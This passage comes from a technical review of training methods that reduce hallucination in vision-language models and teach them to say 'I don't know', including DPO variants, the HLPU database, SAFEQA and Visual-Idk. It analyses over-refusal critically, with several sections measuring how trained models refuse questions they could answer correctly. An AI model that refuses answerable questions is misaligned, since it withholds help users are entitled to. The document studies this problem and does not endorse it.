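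POPE has the same problem because it takes its labels from COCO. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects them and finds that the ranking of models changes noticeably. In *SpecLook* (2026), a study of when models need to look at an image more closely, one procedure gave 234 answers that POPE counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were dropped as ambiguous.

Qi and Wang therefore had three other models answer each question without seeing the label, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the labels on both questions. They trained the model on 12,000 verified pairs, with target answers such as "No, there is one truck, not six." To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in an equal number of general examples, most of which used the original model's own answers as targets.

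The trained model answered 83% of held-out failures correctly, up from 10%. This figure greatly overstates what it learned about images. A simple classifier that saw only the wording of the questions answered 73% of the same failures correctly, because the failures shared patterns. With a black image in place of each photograph, the trained model still got 47.5% right.

Qi and Wang also ran a fairer test on 747 hand-labelled pairs, chosen regardless of whether the model had failed on them. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.4%. The whole gain came from spatial relations, where accuracy rose from 67% to 97%. That improvement held even when the wording pointed to the wrong answer. On negated questions, such as whether there is no toaster in the picture, accuracy fell from 89% to 80%. It fell only when the object was absent, a case that was rare in the negated training questions.

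To test the value of targeting, they also trained the same model on verified pairs drawn at random, regardless of whether it had failed them. The model trained on selected failures scored 8.5 points higher on held-out failures, but only 0.8 points higher on the fairer test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Random pairs improved spatial relations almost as much as selected failures did, to 96%.

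This is the strongest evidence against targeting, and it fits the suspicion that the format and subject of DFTG's questions produced much of its gain. A model's errors may still be useful as training data. About 23% of the random pairs were also failures, so the control contained some 2,700 of them, which may have been enough. The comparison also covers only one model, with one training run per condition. Even if selecting individual failures adds little, diagnosis could still help identify which type of question to train on, in this case spatial relations.

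Checking the labels made a much larger difference. Training on unverified failures lowered accuracy on the fairer test to 80.8%, below the original model's. Accuracy on negated questions about absent objects fell from 88% to 4%.

Even with verified data, training produced some gains that depended on the wording, and it damaged related abilities. On new photographs of one object under another, the original model answered a pair of yes-or-no questions correctly 84.5% of the time, and the trained model 26.4%. The trained model often agreed that the object was "on" the other as well as "under" it. Yet it chose the right caption for all of these photographs, so it could still perceive the relation.

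### Preferred answers that the model could have written

Preference data can also be made specific to a model by choosing preferred answers that the model might plausibly have written. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this is necessary. The DPO loss depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the frozen copy of the model. Suppose training raises the probability of a correction from one in a trillion to one in a million and leaves that of the rejected answer unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the pair has less influence on further training, but the model will still almost never write the correction.

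Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model can never learn an answer to which the frozen copy gives zero probability, because the penalty for moving away from the copy becomes infinite. This extreme case does not arise in practice, since language models give every string some probability. But their measurements support the weaker claim that answers with very low probability are hard to learn, as ordinary DPO barely changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers.

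On this basis they criticise three common ways of making preference pairs. Some researchers insert invented errors into good answers, which trains a model to avoid mistakes it might never make. Others have people or a stronger model correct the model's answers, often in wording the original model is unlikely to use. A third group takes two answers from the model and labels the better one as preferred, but both may contain the same hallucination.

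OPA-DPO uses GPT-4V to correct the model's answers with as few changes as possible. Before DPO, the method fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on reference answers, so that both become probable. Training on 4,800 examples reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that contained a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6% on AMBER. DPO without the preliminary fine-tuning reduced it only to 22.6%, and fine-tuning without DPO reduced it to 23.2%.

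The trained model also became more cautious. It mentioned 47.9% of the objects that were present, down from 51.6%. On POPE's 3,000 adversarial questions, precision rose from 89% to 96% while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Half of these questions ask about objects that are present, so the figures imply that the model wrongly reported about 100 fewer absent objects and missed about 170 more real ones. By this measure it did not get better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones, and much of the improvement may have come from answering "yes" less often.

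Errors also change during training, so a fixed set of them goes out of date. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds preference pairs as the model trains. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, a language model scores them against a reference answer, and the method pairs good answers with bad ones. An image generator then creates a picture that matches the bad answer. The model learns to prefer the good answer to the bad one, and to assign the good answer a higher probability with the real picture than with the generated one.

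In their tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, pairs made during training gave better results than pairs made beforehand, with both DPO and their own loss. OPA-DPO removed more hallucinated objects than OViP did, but it reduced the share of real objects mentioned from 50% to 45% and lowered accuracy on four general benchmarks by a combined 11.8 points. OViP slightly raised both. One comparison again suggests a small benefit from targeting. On a combined hallucination index where higher is better, training with generated pictures based on the model's current errors scored 10.9, and training with random crops of the original photograph scored 9.8.

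### Errors that an object detector cannot find

None of these methods diagnoses mistakes about blur, noise or exposure. Grounding DINO draws boxes around objects, so it can't check a claim about noise across a whole photograph. Blur may also cause a detector to miss a real truck. DFTG would then record the truck as a hallucination and train the model to reject a correct answer. Augustin and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding an image if the detector finds even weak evidence of the object, but they do so only to ensure that the object is absent.

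General datasets do not fill the gap. The prompt for LRV-Instruction lists image quality assessment among the tasks for GPT-4, but the captions and coordinates given to GPT-4 rarely contain evidence of blur.

Diagnosing low-level errors requires a reliable record of how each picture looks. Researchers can blur a sharp photograph and ask the model about both versions, much like the paired questions of Qi and Wang. The label is then certain, although artificial blur may differ from camera shake. For ordinary photographs, someone has to judge the quality, and people disagree about borderline cases. HLPU, an instruction database made for low-level questions, addresses part of this problem.

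Bad labels would matter even more if developers used a model's apparent errors to decide when it should say "I don't know". If more than a third of those errors were due to wrong labels, as in the sample that Qi and Wang checked, the model would learn to refuse many questions it can answer correctly.

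## A database and training method for low-level perception

In 2025, Sun and colleagues used new instruction data to train a model to answer or refuse questions about blur, noise, lighting and composition. Their database, HLPU (Hallucination in Low-level Visual Perception and Understanding), pairs each question with a right answer, a wrong answer and the reply "I don't know". Their training method ranks "I don't know" below the right answer and above the wrong one. The trained model answered more questions correctly and refused many of those it would have got wrong. But the ranking is the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so it is not obvious why the model refused mostly questions it would have got wrong.

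### From descriptions to ranked answers

HLPU starts from human descriptions of pictures. In *Q-Instruct* (2024), Wu, Zhang and colleagues had 39 trained participants describe 18,973 pictures. Most were ordinary photographs, some were AI-generated, and 1,012 were COCO photographs with an artificial distortion. The participants wrote 58,000 descriptions, at least three per picture, averaging 46 words each. Each description covers features such as clarity, lighting and colour, then gives an overall verdict. For most pictures, the participants also saw other people's average quality rating. GPT then turned the descriptions into 76,000 "what" and "how" questions, 57,000 yes-or-no questions and 12,000 longer conversations.

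Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from the descriptions and conversations in Q-Instruct. They report the same question counts as Q-Instruct, 76,000 and 57,000, so they may have reused many of the original questions. The main change they mention is that they asked for detailed answers, whereas Wu and colleagues asked for as few words as possible.

Each of the roughly 200,000 examples then received two more answers. For example, a question might be "How clear is the flower?", with the correct answer "The flower is blurred."

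1. The method masks part of the right answer, here the word "blurred".
2. A model fills the gap without seeing the picture. If it writes "sharp", the result becomes the wrong answer.
3. The method also replaces the masked part with "I don't know", which gives the middle answer.

This procedure requires few resources and keeps the right and wrong answers almost identical. The words before the gap have the same probability in both answers, so their probabilities cancel when training compares the two. The comparison therefore depends on the judgement about blur and on any words that follow it.

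However, a model that guesses at missing information will sometimes be right. Half of the yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", so a model with no other clue would answer correctly about half the time. Sun and colleagues do not describe a step that removes these correct guesses.

The answers labelled correct may also contain errors. The instructions to GPT, printed in the supplement to *Q-Instruct*, allow it to ask about defects that the description does not mention and tell it to answer "No" when unsure. If a participant did not mention noise, GPT could therefore answer that the image has none. Sun and colleagues do not print their own instructions, so it is unclear whether the new questions in HLPU have the same problem. Some of the original questions also have answers that only restate them. In a public sample from Q-Future's *Q-Instruct-DB*, the answer to "Why is there blurring at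 the edges of the image?" is "Due to significant blurring at the edges."

HLPU is probably not targeted instruction data. The paper's text attributes the wrong answers to an unnamed "initial instruction model", but a figure caption attributes them to GPT. If GPT wrote them, they are the kind of invented errors that Yang and colleagues criticise, because the model being trained might never make them. Even if that model had filled the gaps itself, it would have done so without the picture, so its answers would be guesses rather than misperceptions of the image. Ranking these guesses last may still be useful, because many hallucinations come from answering without visual evidence.

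### Two extra encoders

Sun and colleagues trained SAFEQA (Self-Awareness Failure Elimination), a model that extends LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B. It keeps the original image encoder, SigLIP, and adds two Swin Transformer encoders that the researchers had pre-trained on a database of image-quality ratings. One encodes the salient regions, the parts of a picture that attract attention, and the other encodes features related to quality. Each has its own connector, and the language model receives all three kinds of visual token interleaved.

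SigLIP seems to retain a good deal of low-level information. Extra encoders trained on quality ratings could supply what it leaves out, but they may help mainly by presenting low-level information in a form the language model can use more easily.

Sun and colleagues trained SAFEQA in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on the right answers alone, as in ordinary instruction tuning, and then applied their ranking method, ESA-PO (Enhancing Self-Awareness Preference Optimization).

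### A loss for three ranked answers

Direct preference optimisation compares two answers, so a ranking of three needs a more general formula. ESA-PO uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. One first picks the best of all three answers, then the better of the remaining two. The chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward $r$. Write $p$ for the right answer, $d$ for "I don't know" and $n$ for the wrong answer. The probability of the desired ranking is

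$$P(p \succ d \succ n) = \frac{e^{r_p}}{e^{r_p}+e^{r_d}+e^{r_n}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_d}}{e^{r_d}+e^{r_n}}$$

As in DPO, the reward of an answer is $\beta \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is its probability relative to the frozen copy, plus a shared term that cancels. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the data gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\rho_p^{\beta}}{\rho_p^{\beta}+\rho_d^{\beta}+\rho_n^{\beta}} + \log \frac{\rho_d^{\beta}}{\rho_d^{\beta}+\rho_n^{\beta}}\right]$$

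The second term is the DPO loss for a pair in which "I don't know" is preferred and the wrong answer is rejected. Rafailov and colleagues had already extended DPO to longer rankings in this way, so the new element in ESA-PO is using "I don't know" as the middle answer.

At the start of this stage, the model and its copy are identical and all three rewards are equal. The desired ranking then has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the loss is ln 6, or 1.79. Suppose training multiplies the probability of the right answer by $e$ (about 2.7), leaves that of "I don't know" unchanged and divides that of the wrong answer by $e$. The logarithms of the three ratios are 1, 0 and −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Sun and colleagues used, the rewards are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and

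$$P = \frac{1.105}{1.105+1+0.905} \cdot \frac{1}{1+0.905} = 0.367 \times 0.525 = 0.193$$

The loss is now 1.65.

When the three rewards are equal, the gradient of the loss pushes up the rewards of the right answer (with strength 2/3) and "I don't know" (1/6), and pushes down the reward of the wrong answer (5/6). At first, training therefore makes "I don't know" more probable for every question, including those the model always answers correctly. If the other two rewards do not change, training starts to push "I don't know" down only after the wrong answer has fallen to less than about 1/120 of its original probability.

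When the gap-filling model guesses correctly, the same answer is ranked both best and worst, and the two pushes on it nearly cancel. The slopes show that the remaining push makes the right answer less likely and "I don't know" more likely. Correct guesses among the "wrong" answers would therefore encourage needless refusals.

### More right answers and more refusals

Sun and colleagues tested SAFEQA on the 2,990 single-image questions of LLSAVisionQA, again repeating each refused question without the option to refuse.

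| Share of all questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Justified refusals | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| Self-awareness score (sum of the above) | 73.4 | 88.1 |
| Over-refusals | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Wrong answers | 26.3% | 10.0% |

The last two rows follow from the published scores and refusal rates. The self-awareness score rose by 14.7 points, 8.5 from correct answers and 6.2 from justified refusals. This split understates the improvement in accuracy, because the trained model also refused some questions it could answer. If it had answered every question, it would have been right on 83.2%, compared with 73.1% before training, so more than two thirds of the gain in the self-awareness score came from better answers.

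Wrong answers fell from 786 to 300. Correct answers rose by 254 and refusals by 232, so each accounts for about half of this reduction.

| Question type | Refused | Justified | Right when forced to answer | Right when it chose to answer | Share of potential errors refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 52 | 41 | 21% | 87% | 24% |
| What | 98 | 87 | 11% | 93% | 62% |
| How | 109 | 75 | 31% | 87% | 39% |
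| All | 259 | 203 | 22% | 89% | 40% |

SAFEQA refused 40% of "potential errors", the questions it would have got wrong if it had answered them, and only 2% of the questions it would have got right. GPT-4o refused 7.7% and 3.5% respectively. SAFEQA did best on "what" questions. It refused 10.7% of them, and justified refusals made up 9.5 percentage points of that. It refused yes-or-no questions less than half as often as the other types, although the training data ranked "I don't know" second for these too.

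Accuracy rose most, from 68.6% to 81.2%, on questions about distortion in part of a picture. SAFEQA also refused these questions most often (13%), compared with 8% of questions about distortion of the whole picture. On questions about other attributes of the whole picture, such as its colours, accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 79.9%.

SAFEQA's refusals look almost too well chosen. When forced to answer the questions it had refused, it did worse than chance, which a lack of information alone should not cause. It was right on 21% of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, and on 11% of the "what" questions, where guessing would give about 28%.

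One possible reason is the scoring. If a model trained to say "I don't know" kept doing so after that option was removed, its reply would not match the right answer, and the refusal would count as justified. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they treated such replies, but the effect on the total is limited. If SAFEQA had guessed at random on the yes-or-no and "what" questions it refused, justified refusals would have fallen from 6.8% to about 5.7% of all questions. Its accuracy on the questions it had refused would still have been about 34%, far below the 89% on those it chose to answer.

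The figures also don't show how much results vary between training runs. Sun and colleagues report averages over ten repeated tests, but every score corresponds to a whole number of questions, as would happen if the same trained model gave the same answers each time. The main scores for the fifteen other models in the comparison are ones Sun and colleagues published in 2024. The claim that SAFEQA outperforms closed-source models therefore refers to GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

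### What each part contributed

Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and also trained on each part of HLPU separately. They published the results by question type, which is enough to calculate the totals.

| Version | Correct | Justified refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.3% | 6.8% | 88.1 |
| Without the saliency encoder | 77.6% | 5.7% | 83.3 |
| Without the quality encoder | 77.8% | 5.2% | 82.9 |
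| Without fine-tuning on right answers | 74.2% | 3.6% | 77.8 |
| Descriptions and conversations only | 78.2% | 5.0% | 83.2 |
| "What" and "how" questions only | 76.4% | 4.5% | 80.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | 74.0% | 4.0% | 78.0 |
| Before training | 72.8% | 0.6% | 73.4 |

Without the fine-tuning stage, ESA-PO raised correct answers by only 1.4 points and justified refusals by 2.9. The ranking stage alone therefore mainly added refusals, and most of the improvement in accuracy depended on the fine-tuning before it. The table does not include a model with fine-tuning but no ESA-PO, which would have shown how much accuracy the ranking adds and whether better perception alone makes a model refuse more sensibly.

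Earlier results suggest that fine-tuning alone would account for much of the gain. Wu and colleagues tuned four older models on Q-Instruct without any preference optimisation. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on half of the same questions, without the option to refuse. The gains followed a similar pattern: they were larger on distortions than on other attributes, and largest on yes-or-no questions. The older models started from lower scores, so the comparison is only rough.

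Each extra encoder seems to add three to four points of accuracy. But Sun and colleagues did not remove both encoders at once, so it is unclear how well the original LLaVA-OneVision would do with the same training. The version that Jia and colleagues trained reached 80.8% on half of these questions with no saliency encoder and no training to refuse.

Surprisingly, training on HLPU's descriptions and conversations improved yes-or-no answers more than training on its yes-or-no questions did (78.7% correct compared with 77.0%). A full description covers several features of a picture, so each example carries more information than a single "yes" or "no".

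The tendency to refuse that the model learned from yes-or-no questions alone carried over to "how" questions. Justified refusals rose from none to 4.1%, while correct answers stayed at 68.6%. The model refused selectively, since random refusals would have replaced many correct answers.

Sun and colleagues also compared ESA-PO with DPO and two of its variants, cDPO and IPO. cDPO allows for some preference labels being wrong, and IPO aims for a limited gap between the preferred and rejected answers to prevent overfitting. They report that ESA-PO improved self-awareness most, but they show the results only in a chart of selected measures.

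It is also unclear whether the other methods used the "I don't know" answers. Sun and colleagues describe ordinary DPO as using only positive and negative answers. If they ran it that way, the DPO model had no examples in which refusing was better than being wrong, and any advantage of ESA-PO could come from the extra answers instead of the loss. A fairer comparison would have given DPO all three pairs: right over "I don't know", "I don't know" over wrong, and right over wrong.

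### Photographs in both the training and test data

Some of the test photographs were probably also in the training data. Zhang and colleagues took 800 of the 2,990 pictures in Q-Bench+ from SPAQ, a collection of 11,125 smartphone photographs. Wu and colleagues list 10,797 SPAQ photographs among the sources of Q-Instruct. That leaves 328 unused, so at least 472 of the test photographs must also be in Q-Instruct. Elsewhere in their paper, Wu and colleagues give the share of SPAQ seen in training as 95.26%, which lowers the minimum to about 270.

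The real overlap may be much larger, because the two datasets share other sources. If their creators chose pictures independently and at random, about 1,170 of the test pictures (39%) would appear in both. These numbers apply to SAFEQA if HLPU kept all of Q-Instruct's pictures and if LLSAVisionQA, which matches Q-Bench+ in size and sources, uses the same pictures as Q-Bench+. Sun and colleagues do not mention removing shared pictures.

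*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for removing test material from training data. It removes a training example only if both its image and its text match a test example. A match in only one does not prove leakage, because datasets often legitimately reuse an image with different questions, and a standard question can accompany thousands of unrelated images.

Low-level questions are especially likely to fail this double check, because the number of things to ask about how a picture looks is limited. The public extract from Q-Instruct includes "Is the picture blurry?", and the test file published by Wu, in *LLVisionQA-QBench*, includes "Is this picture blurry?", though about a different photograph. But any photograph in both datasets has at least three training descriptions, which typically cover clarity, lighting, colour and composition. The test file leaves out the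 correct answers, so a model can't memorise them directly, but it could still learn from a training description that the same photograph is blurred.

The improvement is unlikely to come entirely from memorising the training pictures. Wu and colleagues measured how well models' quality scores matched human ratings, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the pictures in the same order. After training on Q-Instruct, the correlation rose by 0.40 and 0.30 on the two collections that supplied most of the training pictures, and by an average of 0.24 on three collections that supplied none.

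Even so, SAFEQA's scores probably overstate its performance on new photographs. It would have scored 83.2% if it had answered every question, slightly above the 82% that Zhang and colleagues report for senior-level people on half of these questions. Q-Instruct and Q-Bench+ also come from overlapping research teams, so a model may learn those teams' conventions, such as where "acceptable" clarity ends and "good" begins.

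Anyone with both datasets could measure the overlap by comparing file names, which are unchanged from the source collections. Sun and colleagues could also report results by source. For example, the 200 test pictures from a collection of computer-generated images have no counterpart in Q-Instruct. If SAFEQA improved as much on these as on the smartphone photographs, the overlap would matter little.

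### Why the refusals are selective

The simplest explanation is that training made the model more likely to refuse overall, and its existing uncertainty determined which questions it refused. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 90% on an easy question and 40% on a hard one, and gives "I don't know" 3% on both. If training makes "I don't know" 20 times as probable relative to everything else, its weight rises to 60, which is below 90 but above 40. The model now refuses only the hard question, although it has learned nothing new about its own limits.

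The ranking loss could also teach the model which kinds of question to refuse, even though no label marks them. Suppose many training photographs look alike to the model, but half are sharp and half are blurred. "Sharp" is the best answer for half of them and the worst for the rest, so the training updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. "I don't know" always ranks second, and every example raises its probability.

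One can work out where this leads. As the model cannot tell the photographs apart, it has to give "sharp" and "blurred" the same reward. Let $u$ be the exponential of the amount by which the reward of "I don't know" exceeds theirs. The desired ranking then has probability

$$\frac{1}{2+u} \cdot \frac{u}{1+u}$$

which is highest when $u = \sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means that complete training would make "I don't know" $(\sqrt{2})^{10} = 32$ times as probable as before, relative to either answer. If "sharp" is right for 60% of the similar-looking photographs, the same calculation gives equal increases for "sharp" and "I don't know". Above 60%, "sharp" gains more.

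The fixed ranking therefore favours refusal where the model cannot distinguish right from wrong, and answering where it can. But these factors apply to the model's probabilities from before this stage, so a model that almost never refused then might still answer everything. The calculation also assumes that the wrong answer in the training data is always the other option and that training reaches the lowest possible loss, though Sun and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data.

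HLPU's wrong answers are what a model would guess from the text alone, and the loss ranks "I don't know" above them. Another possibility, then, is that SAFEQA learned to refuse when it leans towards such a guess and the picture does not clearly support it. It would then give that guess when it could not refuse, which would help to explain why its forced answers were worse than chance. Researchers could check by asking it the refused questions without the pictures and comparing its answers with the forced ones.

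The overlap between training and test photographs could have a similar effect. A model that answers confidently about familiar pictures and hesitantly about new ones would appear self-aware when it was only recognising its training data.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could take the model fine-tuned on right answers and add a fixed bonus to the score of "I don't know", large enough to produce 259 refusals. If the same share of these refusals were justified as with ESA-PO, then ESA-PO would have changed how readily the model refuses but not how well it distinguishes questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. If the share were higher with ESA-PO, some of the selectivity would come from the ranking. A more direct way to teach selective refusal is to sample the model's answers to each question repeatedly and train it to prefer "I don't know" only where it usually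 fails.

### What the tests leave out

Every test question is multiple choice and includes "I don't know" as an option. A user who asks whether a photograph is sharp doesn't provide that option, so the model would have to say unprompted that it is unsure. SAFEQA may do this, because HLPU's training answers are written in ordinary text, but Sun and colleagues did not measure how often. In long descriptions, where the training data replaces only part of the answer, it would be useful for the model to describe the lighting but decline to judge the focus, which a multiple-choice test cannot detect.

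The questions also mostly concern abilities a model lacks, so the results do not show whether SAFEQA would decline to judge a photograph whose blur was no longer visible after resizing, or one that was not attached.

Training may also have affected SAFEQA's other abilities. The supplement to *Q-Instruct* reports that tuned models became worse at general tasks, especially those that depend on language or reasoning. One model fell from 74.4% to 71.4% on MMBench, a general test of vision-language models. Sun and colleagues report no general tests, which leaves open whether SAFEQA lost similar skills or began to refuse ordinary questions about objects.

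The paper, published in *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology* in 2025, does not link to code, trained weights or the HLPU database. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Other researchers could rebuild much of the database from the public Q-Instruct data, but they would have to choose their own model to fill in the masked words, and that choice determines which errors the trained model learns to avoid.

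## Teaching refusal from tests of what the model knows

Developers can reward refusal only where tests show that the model tends to fail, rather than use one ranking for every question as ESA-PO does. Researchers first tried this selective approach with text-only language models.

### Origins in text-only models

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The trained model still answers, but marks some of its answers as doubtful. In a variant, they asked each question ten times and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most. The variant was generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

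Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model to refuse outright when it did not know the answer. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each trivia question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were right. By this standard, the model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions. It answered 37% correctly when it was only instructed to say "I don't know" if unsure. Fine-tuning on its own correct answers and on refusals reduced correct answers to 29%, because the model refused 19% of the questions although it knew the answers. DPO after a round of fine-tuning raised correct answers to 39%.

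Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on refusal data built from two other models' answers. Correct answers fell to 18% and 9%, and they conclude that refusal data must come from the model being trained. But the other models' datasets also contained more refusals, which could explain much of the drop. A fairer test would have kept the share of refusals the same across datasets.

### How Visual-Idk sorts questions

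*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model. Its dataset, Visual-Idk, draws on InfoSeek, a collection of factual questions about things in photographs.

1. A stronger model filters the questions. It keeps those with a clear photograph and a precise answer that nobody could give just by looking at the picture or reading text in it.
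2. LLaVA answers each remaining question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. Otherwise it counts as unknown.
4. Each question becomes a preference pair. For a known question, the right answer is preferred to "I don't know". For an unknown one, "I don't know" is preferred to the wrong answer that the model gave most confidently.

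Two of the paper's test examples, with hypothetical counts added, show how the preference reverses. One photograph was taken in Norway. If LLaVA names Norway in nine answers out of ten, the question is known, and the pair trains the model to prefer "Norway" to "I don't know". For another photograph, the model wrongly answers "Thomas Telford", the name of a British engineer. If it is right only twice in ten tries, the question is unknown, and the pair trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to "Thomas Telford".

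A threshold of 70% suits a user for whom a wrong answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. A question the model gets right 60% of the time has a 38% chance of being counted as known, and one it gets right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of being counted as unknown.

Song and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the preferred answers with three kinds of preference optimisation: DPO, CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). CPO and ORPO need no frozen copy of the model. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

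$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}, \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \quad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{1-\pi(y)}$$

The first term makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more probable. The second, the preference term, is weighted by $\lambda$ and is small when the odds of the preferred answer are much higher than those of the rejected answer $y_l$. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 2% on the second question and "Thomas Telford" 50%. The odds are about 0.02 and 1, so the preference term is 3.9. If training changes the probabilities to 50% and 20%, the term falls to 0.22. On the first question, with 60% for "Norway" and 10% for "I don't know", the term starts at 0.07, so that pair has little influence.

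### The cost in correct answers

Song and colleagues tested the models on 3,000 questions, about 60% of them known. Their main measure, the Truthful rate, is the percentage of questions that a model either answers correctly or refuses when they are unknown. A model that refused everything would score about 40%. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the last column comes from prompts that told the model to say "I don't know" when it did not know and gave an example refusal.

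| Training | Correct answers | Unknown questions refused | Truthful rate | Truthful rate, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0 | 66.5 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9 to 67.3, is for CPO with prompting. Without prompting, plain fine-tuning had the highest Truthful rate but lost a quarter of the model's correct answers. ORPO lost none, but refused only about a third of the unknown questions. The paper does not separate over-refusals from wrong answers, so a user who minds errors more than refusals cannot tell which model to prefer.

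The fine-tuned model did not refuse at random. The unknown questions it refused made up 32.7% of all questions. If it had refused at random, often enough to reduce its correct answers to 34.4%, it would have refused about a quarter of all questions, and the unknown ones among them would have made up 10% of the total.

DPO removed most of the refusals that fine-tuning had taught. Song and colleagues describe it as a second stage, applied to the fine-tuned model. Unknown questions that the model refused fell from 32.7% to 5.5% of the total, probably because "I don't know" appears in every preference pair and is the rejected answer in about 60% of them.

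The labels are also somewhat unreliable. They marked 60% of the questions as known, but before training the model answered only 45.8% of all the questions correctly. It therefore failed on at least 23% of the questions labelled as known, perhaps because the prompts or the marking differed between the two stages. It should have answered nearly all of them correctly, especially as the final test used its most probable answer instead of a random sample.

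InBoL, an earlier method introduced in *Drawing the Line* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), had a similar drawback. It also starts by sampling LLaVA-1.5's answers. It covers answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, although Song and colleagues describe it as being about questions that are unanswerable by nature. It sets two thresholds for the share of sampled answers that are correct, 80% and 20%, and treats questions between them as mixed. It also adds questions that can't be answered from the picture, some made by pairing a question with the wrong picture.

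InBoL's fine-tuning leaves out the mixed questions. Its preference training, called confidence-aware DPO, uses each of them in two pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[c \cdot f(\text{right} \succ \text{wrong}) + (1-c) \cdot f(\text{refusal} \succ \text{wrong})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the logarithm from the DPO loss and $c$ is the share of sampled answers that were correct. If the model answered correctly six times out of ten, the pair that favours the correct answer has a weight of 0.6 and the pair that favours refusal has a weight of 0.4.

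Because LLaVA-1.5-7B refused no questions on four general tests before training, its published scores can be used to compare its fall in accuracy after training with the fall that the same number of random refusals would have caused. The table shows both in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy before | Fine-tuning: refused | Fall | Fall if random | Weighted DPO: refused | Fall | Fall if random |
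|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.1 | 28.5 | 17.6% | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| GQA | 59.7% | 23.9% | 9.2 | 14.2 | 13.0% | −0.8 | 7.7 |
| MMBench | 62.8% | 39.1% | 16.4 | 24.5 | 18.1% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| MMMU | 34.7% | 69.7% | 19.5 | 24.2 | 56.7% | 15.0 | 19.7 |

On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions that need some background knowledge, the fine-tuned model's refusals were only slightly better than random. Weighted DPO was more selective, and its accuracy on GQA even rose slightly. On MMMU's university-level questions, both methods lost almost as many correct answers as random refusal would have. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which sensible refusals would also lose.

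The weighting itself seems to help somewhat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues score a right answer as one point, a refusal as zero and an error as minus one. On tests unlike the training data, the 7B model averaged 31.7 with weighting and 26.1 with ordinary DPO on the same pairs. For the 13B model, the difference was only 1.3 points.

### Do the refusals come from self-knowledge?

Song and colleagues argue that their model recognises its own limits and has not just memorised when to refuse, partly because the training carried over to other kinds of question. They tested this on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, which they balanced so that half the questions were unknown. They prompted both the model trained with ORPO and the untrained model to refuse when unsure. The trained model had a Truthful rate of 63.8, compared with 56.1 for the untrained model. Refusals of unknown questions rose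 by 9.9 points and correct answers fell by 2.2. This is reasonable evidence that selective refusal extends beyond the training questions.

The tests on blurred photographs and medical images are much weaker evidence, because Song and colleagues counted only refusals as truthful. A model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The blurred and obscured photographs come from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own pictures. The fine-tuned model refused 95.6% of them, compared with 84.3% for the untrained model and 82.8% after DPO. On medical images, CPO scored highest, with 93.9%. Those questions have correct answers, but a correct answer would have counted as untruthful.

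The high starting figure on VizWiz is probably due largely to prompting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only 9% of unanswerable VizWiz questions when it was not instructed to refuse. To show that a model refuses because of the blur, researchers would also need to ask it similar questions about clear photographs, which it should answer.

Song and colleagues also made the model produce "I don't know" on every question and measured the response's average log-probability per token.

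| Questions | Before training | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Known | −0.88 | −0.76 |
| Unknown | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Gap | 0.08 | 0.13 |

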